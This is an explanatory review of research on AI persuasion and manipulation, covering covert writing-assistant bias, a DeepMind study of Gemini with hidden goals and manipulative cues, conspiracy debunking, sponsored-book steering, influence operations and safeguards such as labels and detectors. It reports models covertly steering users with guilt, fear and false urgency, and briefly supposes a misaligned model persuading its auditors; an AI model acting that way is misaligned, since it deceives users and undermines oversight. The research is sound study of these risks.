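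Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about whether their methods show people good reasons. On his view, a campaign that has a model produce many factual claims because this wins votes, without caring whether the claims are true, would be manipulative even if they all turned out to be true.

### Writing assistants with opinions

A writing assistant can influence people while they are expressing their own opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3, a model now long out of date, by asking 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The others were split into two groups and saw suggested text about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. In one group, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media was good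 for society. In the other, they made it argue that social media was bad for society.

People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in any given sentence that social media was good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, because people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most closely. But people who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that shifted towards the model's view, and only 11.5% of all sentences came entirely from the model.

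In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Across all answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Only 10% of people who agreed with their assistant and 30% of those who disagreed noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

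Jakesch and colleagues didn't record opinions before people wrote, or test whether reading the same arguments would have had the same effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that did both.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before they started. People who got the suggestions ended up more favourable to testing than people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, though this result is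 less certain because people chose whether to accept them.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. People who then wrote with a biased version of GPT-4 moved towards its side. Telling them about the bias, whether before or after, didn't reduce the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers measured only short-term effects.

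For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their writing sessions. The language model's suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. They then stopped thinking about their own view and started deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so its topic still ended up in their post.

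Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that topics in the assistant's suggestions tended to appear in people's essays, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. Interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

Suggestions don't always have this much influence. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed findings on gender bias. In one experiment, people continued to write stereotyped stories even when the model suggested single words that went against the stereotype.

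The writing assistants put no pressure on people, and people usually thought about a suggestion before accepting it. Hidden influence seems the best description, since so few noticed the bias. But people who were warned about the bias shifted their views just as much, which is a problem for this account. Susser and colleagues could reply that these people knew the assistant was biased but didn't notice how it was affecting them. Noggle's account also fits, because a biased assistant keeps drawing a writer's attention to one side of the question.

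### Can a model manipulate without intending to?

Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistants opinions on purpose, but they point out that a model can also acquire them by accident. If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, an accidental bias can't be manipulation. This requirement seems too strict even for people. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

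The Encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that make people buy more. It could end up using the same tricks as a dishonest salesman, though nobody planned them. Post-training can also make a model sycophantic without anyone planning it.

Some philosophers say that technology like this manipulates people only in a looser sense. Others drop the requirement of intention or apply it to the people responsible for the technology. These answers lead to different judgements about particular models:

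- **The model's intentions.** If a model has none, then nothing it writes is manipulative, even if it invents a deadline to rush someone into a purchase. This excuses too much.
- **How the text works.** An invented deadline misleads a buyer whoever wrote it. But someone who judged only the text might see nothing wrong with the covert chatbot's brief remarks about basic income.
- **The deployer's aims.** The covert chatbot's instructions show what was wrong with it. But a company that wanted only to inform its customers could still deploy a model that invents deadlines.

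Under Klenk's idea of carelessness, a well-meaning company may be at fault for not checking what its model wrote. It makes sense to judge whether a reader was manipulated from the text and its setting, and who is to blame from the aims and precautions of the people behind the model. Neither judgement depends on whether a model can have intentions.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They count only deliberate interference with a person's reasoning as manipulation and distinguish two ways it can be harmful.

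Harm in the process is the interference itself, which manipulation causes even if it fails or has a good result. For example, a man might guilt-trip a friend out of going back to an abusive partner. She may be better off, but it would have been better to persuade her honestly. Harm in the outcome is a change in belief or behaviour that is bad for the person. Honest advice can also cause this harm if it turns out to be wrong. The EU's ban on manipulative AI systems depends on significant harm, so it is mainly about outcomes.

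The evaluation consisted of nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

About a third of the participants then read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and Gemini had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers had also told Gemini to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

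The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or invent one
- attacks on an out-group, including unfair blame
- attempts to make people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media
- attempts to make people doubt their own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model checked Gemini's responses for these cues, but only in the public policy studies. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. If each response independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because some conversations are likely to contain several responses with cues.

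Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation with a human participant. The researchers tested it without one only in simulated conversations, with another model playing the participant. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of responses when Gemini was just helping someone decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. This suggests that a goal can lead a model to use manipulative cues even if nobody asks for them.

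The table shows how many people changed sides, out of those who had started on the opposite side from the cards or from Gemini.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Using more cues didn't consistently make Gemini more persuasive. On public policy topics, cues were more than three times as common when Gemini was instructed to use them, but the share of people who changed sides was three percentage points higher, a difference that could be chance. On health topics, the instructions made a clear difference.

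Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemini on four outcomes in each subject. The version told to use cues did clearly better in three of the 12 comparisons and clearly worse in none. The results therefore don't show that manipulation is useless, but the cues may not have caused the differences, because only the other version was told not to deceive people. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance and health studies, so we don't know how many Gemini used there.

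Gemini had less effect on what people did. In the policy studies, 34% of people who read the cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% to 40% of those who talked to Gemini. In finance, the share who invested part of a bonus rose from 52% to between 60% and 62%. Gemini had no clear effect on donations, on requests for financial advice or on either action in the health studies.

Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions were more likely to. But Gemini may have appealed to guilt mostly when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt makes people harder to persuade.

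Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, but fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already held.

The cards were one-sided too, so comparing them with Gemini shows how much more persuasive a conversation was than reading, but not how far either moved people from what they would have decided alone. The results also include people whom Gemini persuaded with good arguments. Someone who moved money from the risky fund to the safe one may have made a better choice. Both funds were imaginary, and since the researchers couldn't ethically cause real harm, they measured changes in belief and behaviour instead.

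The cue counts are also rough. The model that looked for cues matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of harder ones.

The cues also don't include the hidden goal. If manipulation is hidden influence, Gemini may have been manipulating people even in the 91% of responses where it had only the hidden goal and used no cues. People in the policy studies who talked to this version rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective.

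## What harm and what good can persuasive models do?

Google DeepMind's researchers were looking for harm from persuasive models. Conspiracy theories are a good subject for studying the models' benefits, because many people believe them and few ways of talking people out of them have worked.

### Arguing with believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot of supposed evidence, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can respond to the specific reasons a person gives.

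The two main experiments involved 2,190 American believers. Each described a theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, now an older model, summarized the theory in one sentence. Participants then rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. Software assigned 60% of participants to three rounds of conversation in which the model argued against the theory, using instructions that included their reasons for believing it. The others talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

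In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, which used slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points. The abstract describes this as a reduction of about 20%, meaning the average rating fell by a fifth of its starting value. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory stopped believing it, meaning they ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

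The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and detected no return to the old belief. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original ratings, the effect would have been 12.7 points. By contrast, only about a seventh of AI's effect on policy attitudes remained five to ten months after the contest with human experts. The longer gap could explain the difference, but the subject may matter too. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence was false has little reason to start believing it again, whereas people keep hearing new arguments on both sides of a policy debate. Costello and colleagues think the effect lasted because people had thought carefully about the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts.

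The conversations also reduced belief in 15 other well-known theories, by about 3 points, and made people more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their own theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model didn't clearly reduce belief in these, but there were too few cases to draw a firm conclusion.

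Later trials found similar effects in harder conditions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attack was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to a model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something irrelevant. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that debunking also worked when people thought the AI was human.

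*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites an average fall in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The figure comes from the AI Trials Observatory, a review that Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg published in November 2026 and plan to keep updating. The effects reported from the two 2024 experiments were much larger, at 1.15 and 0.79. Part of the difference may come from measuring the effects in standard deviations. Everyone in those experiments started in the upper half of the scale, so their ratings were close together, and a fall of 16.8 points came to more than one standard deviation. When the researchers repeated the test on a less attentive group of survey takers, a fall of 11 points came to only 0.53 standard deviations.

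All of this evidence comes from experiments. Costello and colleagues propose that search engines could respond to conspiracy-related searches with tailored corrections, and that AI accounts could reply to people who spread conspiracy theories online, but they doubt that many committed believers would choose to talk to a chatbot about their beliefs. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their beliefs, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

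### Vaccines, prejudice and political knowledge

Results are less impressive when a chatbot has to compete with other sources of information. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes two experiments on vaccine safety and American crime rates, in which people asked ChatGPT, searched the web, or did no research. Those who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs than those who did no research, but the experiments found no clear difference in accuracy between ChatGPT users and web searchers. On science more generally, Tappin cites a 2026 review that compared chatbots with material from expert bodies such as the World Health Organization. The chatbots did better or equally well in some experiments and worse in others. Fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT were also less useful than those by human researchers for telling true headlines from false ones.

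*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found much the same in Britain. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web did, across different issues, models and instructions. This suggests that chatbots neither leave voters misinformed nor inform them better than a search engine does. However, most of the models in these studies are old, and current chatbots can search the web themselves.

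The same research included a survey of 2,499 people, which found that up to 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 UK election. Anthropic found that elections and voting made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in September 2026. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who asks about the election in one of 50 chatbot conversations that week counts fully in the survey, though that conversation is only 2% of their use. The survey also covered the last week of a campaign.

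ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that short dialogues with AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. This was a demanding test because prejudice, religion and ethnic identity may all help to sustain such beliefs, and prejudice should be harder to change than a mistaken belief about crime rates. The result leaves open how much the prejudice itself changed, since a person can accept that Jews didn't cause the COVID-19 pandemic and still dislike them.

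### Selling books

Training and running models is expensive, and companies have begun to experiment with sponsored content in chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer shoppers. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a Kindle book from a catalogue and receive it after the study. Software had randomly designated one in five titles as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, while others asked a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

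| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so a good position on the search page had very little effect. Instructions to persuade made a large difference with every model. Labels and a warning reduced the effect, but the reduction could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose cut its gain over random choice by about half, but readers still chose sponsored books far more often than they did with the search page.

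The detection score is zero for readers who noticed no bias. For the others, it is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. The main difficulty was noticing the bias at all. Only 22% of readers who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time.

It's harder to say whether the readers were worse off. After choosing, they could exchange the book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between versions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had created genuine conviction. That seems too generous, because around two-thirds of the readers preferred the dollar, which suggests most of them didn't care much which book they had picked. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 more points in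 the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. A real sponsor would most want to promote whatever earned it the most profit, and a bad loan can do far more damage than a bad book. The experiment shows that this kind of steering is possible without measuring how much people would lose by it.

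### Influence operations and fraud

There is better evidence of actual misuse in politics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates eight of them on the six-category scale that OpenAI's early reports also used. A Kenyan operation that wrote posts in batches of 50, to look like spontaneous public opinion, was in the lowest category. Three operations were in the second category, three in the third and one in the fourth. The report does not rate the ninth, which worked through Russian state media.

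In the largest operation by volume, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. The agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, and sometimes rewrote one story to take opposite sides for different audiences. Most of the articles got little visible response from real people.

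The operation in the fourth category already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that investigators say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded. The station broadcast this material every day. These cases suggest that attention is harder to get than persuasive text, although a model clearly helps an organisation that already has listeners produce more material for them.

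Only one of the cases closely resembles the experiments on conversation. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They used Claude to discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was helping to write the messages. The contacts would have trusted the activist already, so the operators relied on his ethos. None of the experiments on debaters and canvassers tested the effect of existing trust, because their persuaders were all strangers.

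The ratings measure how far material spread, which is weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic also sees only the operations it catches, and has to rely on outside research once the material leaves Claude.

Readers may also be finding AI-written falsehoods more believable. The Social Science Research Council's notice *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. Participants in more recent studies rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible than those in earlier studies did, but were more sceptical of fake images and video. A reader can find a text credible without changing their mind, so these ratings are weaker evidence of persuasion than a measured change in belief.

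Fraudsters can use persuasive models to target individuals, since one victim can bring in enough money to justify a long conversation. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance-scam bot powered by AI models, which Particle News describes as a Telegram bot designed to hold emotionally persuasive chats in several languages. Anthropic's 2026 report also mentions a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. These reports show that criminals build and sell such tools, but not how many people lost money to them who wouldn't have fallen for a human swindler.

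Particle News also reports that a criminal had Claude draft psychologically targeted ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. These demands are closer to coercion than persuasion, because the victims were responding to a threat.

### Who gains power?

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought South African politics into unrelated conversations. The episode shows that a widely used chatbot can start pushing a political claim on its users, but we don't know if it changed anyone's opinion. Velez and colleagues use it to illustrate the fear that a company could alter its model's instructions or training to steer what millions of people believe.

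Persuasive models could concentrate power among the people who can afford them or the people who build them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign, lobbying firm or fundraiser with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates. Developers could use a model to persuade their own users, or decide who else may use it. Both arguments depend on the premise that the supply of skilled labour used to limit persuasion. Wojtowicz, in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, describes the concern that AI will let governments and firms manipulate beliefs on a new scale at almost no cost.

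Low cost is also the main argument that persuasive models can do good. The parents on Hill Street can't hire a lobbyist, but a model can help them find accident figures, draft a letter and answer the bus company's objections. Small charities could raise money with an AI that does better than professional canvassers. They don't necessarily need the best model, since researchers made a small open model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o by having a reward model choose among its drafts. And if both sides of a dispute can argue well, their efforts may largely cancel out, as strong opposing frames did in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

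This is a good argument for groups that already have someone's attention. A council has to deal with the letters it receives, so a better letter from the parents could help. But a model doesn't buy advertising or get voters to reply to a text message, and a rich campaign can still pay for more of both. Models also help people who only pretend to be a small group. In Bangladesh, one person used software and 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 invented news stories supporting a party that had lost power. If a council can no longer tell whether 50 letters came from 50 parents or one person with a model, it may take all of them less seriously, including the real ones.

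The companies that build popular chatbots are in a different position because people come to them. The eight-week experiment on basic income suggests that slipping political remarks into other conversations achieves little and may put users off. But the book experiment found a large effect when people had asked for a recommendation. If that holds for other choices, a company has the most influence over users who ask its chatbot to help them choose, such as which novel to read or which candidate for judge to vote for. Small groups gain nothing from cheap advocacy in these conversations unless the chatbot presents their case fairly.

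Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could persuade the people auditing it to make the wrong decision.

### Compared with what?

Tappin argues that whether using a chatbot is harmful or beneficial depends on what people would have done otherwise. In one of his examples, four weeks with a therapy chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with being on a waiting list. Waiting may itself make people feel worse. Therabot might look less effective compared with a human therapist, but the waiting list is the right comparison for someone who can't get one.

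He makes a similar point about the research by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy. In one experiment, they instructed the less flattering model to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The human advice came from columnists and Reddit commenters who did not know the people they advised. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague would otherwise probably have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side as readily as the flattering chatbot.

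The harm from a chatbot that sells books also depends on what readers would otherwise have used. Of every 100 readers who used the openly persuasive version without labels, 61 chose a sponsored book. If they would otherwise have used the search page, where 22 in 100 chose one, the chatbot redirected 39 of them. If they would have used a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, the persuasive version redirected 34. If they would have asked a bookseller who earned a commission on certain titles, the number might be much smaller, but the experiment didn't test this. The harm to each redirected reader depends on how much more they would have liked the book they didn't choose.

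The debunking experiment used a control conversation about firefighters or pets, so it compared the chatbot with a few minutes in which nobody challenges the theory. A believer who would otherwise have spent that time watching videos that support the theory may benefit more than the experiment measured. Judging by the trials on vaccines and political knowledge, the chatbot may add very little for a believer who would have looked up the evidence with a search engine.

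To choose between these comparisons, researchers need to know what chatbots are replacing. Tappin notes that browsing records show people click through to fewer websites when a search page includes an AI summary. But such records can't show whether someone who asked a chatbot about vaccines would otherwise have asked a doctor.

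## What can limit harmful persuasion by models?

A safeguard that weakens all persuasion would also make chatbots worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Telling a model to argue truthfully mostly avoided this problem in the conspiracy experiments, but it works only if whoever writes the system prompt wants the model to be truthful. Other safeguards are meant to protect readers from persuaders who don't want that.

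### Labels on AI-written text

The simplest proposal is to tell readers when an AI wrote a text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.1 points (interval −1.7 to 2.0). It also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

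Among people told that an AI had written the message, 95% believed an AI had written it, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Most readers took in the label but didn't treat it as a reason to discount the arguments. This seems sensible, because the council can't judge whether Hill Street really had four accidents by knowing that a model wrote the letter about it. However, the label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and the experiment reflects only how Americans saw AI in 2024.

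Labels on images seem to work better than labels on text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated pictures reduced belief in what the pictures implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture loses its value as evidence that something happened if a model made it, but an argument's value doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

Labeling a chatbot as AI may not tell people anything they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one shown before and during the conversation. In every group, at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to an AI.

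Labels can also weaken useful messages. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

### Warnings about purpose and bias

A third group in the British experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a given position, use facts and evidence, and hide its goal. Attitudes in this group moved by only 6.3 points. People also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. This fits a theory from consumer psychology that people resist persuasion when they recognise what someone is trying to do to them. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most.

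A much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence lesson on 3,208 Americans in two studies. The lesson explained that language models can make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that their answers may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models had instructions to change the participants' views.

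The lesson reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. When Orchinik and Rand combined the same results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The two methods weight topics differently, so the 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. In the second study, also telling some people which side the model would take made no clear difference.

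In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warning people about an LLM's political bias makes it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view. Among people who had seen no warning, agreement with their original view fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale.

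| Warning before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| AI may be biased, though its developers try to prevent this | No clear effect |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 23% |
| The same, plus its developer's chief executive has ties to the other party | 28% |

The general notice had no effect here, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general lesson worked. One likely reason is that the notice described bias as an accident that developers try to correct, while the lesson warned that someone might be using the model to persuade. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in subject and in the models' tasks, but it fits the results for labels. A label that identifies a text as AI-written doesn't tell readers which way it leans, while a warning about its purpose or political side gives them a reason to look for what it leaves out.

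Warnings don't always help. Labels and a warning made no clear difference to how many readers chose sponsored books, and telling people that a writing assistant was biased didn't stop it from shifting their views. Readers may not mind that a publisher paid for a book recommendation, and people may be too busy writing an essay to question each suggestion.

An alternative is to point out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative replies, highlighted the wording, and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

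Twelve people had tried an early version, which helped shape the final design. They used the tags under individual messages but mostly ignored a side panel listing every tactic, because it was too much to read. The tags added little when the manipulation was already obvious. Everyone in the main experiment talked to a manipulative model, so we don't know how often the interface would flag honest advice or discourage people from taking it.

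### The cost of making people suspicious

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warnings made people less likely to be persuaded by arguments that most economists think are right. Without a warning, 34% of participants completely dropped their original view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't simply refusing to listen.

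The strongest warning contained only true statements. Democrats read that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had donated to many Democrats. A politician who disliked what chatbots said about a policy could therefore discredit the chatbots with either party by choosing facts that party would dislike. A model can make a conspiracy theory sound plausible in the same way, by using true statements selectively.

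Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI after their lesson. This is encouraging, but people could trust AI as much as before and still reject a good argument in the conversation they had just been warned about. In the conspiracy research, telling believers that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference to the AI's effect on their beliefs, though the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable reduction. A warning may weaken an argument built on checkable facts less than one about values, but nobody has shown this in a direct comparison.

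### Can software find the persuasion?

Showing warnings only when they are needed requires software that can recognise persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues tested such software on about 65,000 texts in six languages. The table shows how well models detected persuasion in English news articles, in subtle rewrites of them, and in texts that models wrote freely from summaries. The score combines the share of persuasive texts that a detector finds with the share of texts it flags that are actually persuasive. A perfect detector scores 1.

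| Detector | Human text | Subtle rewrite | Written freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These scores need a baseline. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that called every text persuasive would find all of them and be right half the time:

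*score = 2 × (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.67*

None of the detectors beat this on subtle rewrites, and GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than half of them. On arguments from Reddit, the detectors scored only 0.62 to 0.67 even for human texts. The pattern was similar in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. All four detectors are old, and newer ones may do better, but persuaders can use newer models too. Producing the subtle rewrites took only two sentences of instructions.

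The subtle rewrites used "might" more often than the human texts, while the strengthened versions used more comparatives and superlatives. A detector that relies on such signs will catch clumsy persuasion first. It also can't distinguish harmful persuasion from harmless persuasion, since a charity's appeal and a fraudster's may use the same techniques. If a social network removed everything flagged by a perfect detector of persuasion, it would remove most political argument.

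### What developers promise

Developers can see who is using their models and can refuse some requests. OpenAI's policy on persuasion has changed twice. In its first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 plan for managing dangerous abilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. A model posed the highest level of persuasion risk if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

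OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that many of the problems also need "solutions at a systemic or societal level".

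According to Fortune (2025), some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem, and that it might not stay that way as models improve. The evidence so far mostly supports OpenAI on reversibility. Most of a conversation's effect on policy attitudes was gone within a year, and a second model could undo the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory. But a person who changes their mind back can't recover a vote or a payment to a fraudster. Persuasion also clearly meets the requirement that a risk be measurable.

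In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. Unlike the other three, this risk has no levels of severity, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks that monitoring models after release may deal with these risks better than testing them beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because of cybersecurity.

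Monitoring is well suited to influence operations and fraud because they depend on accounts and targets that no test of a model would include. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who approached American men in the medical professions by replying to their posts about golf. But monitoring can't cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers. It also offers weak protection against a company that steers its own users, because that company would be monitoring itself.

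Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Researchers can't ethically test for severe harm directly. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that counting manipulative cues before release might substitute for such tests, but the counts didn't consistently predict how many people Gemini persuaded.

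The companies also have rules for political use. In August 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids making misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive.

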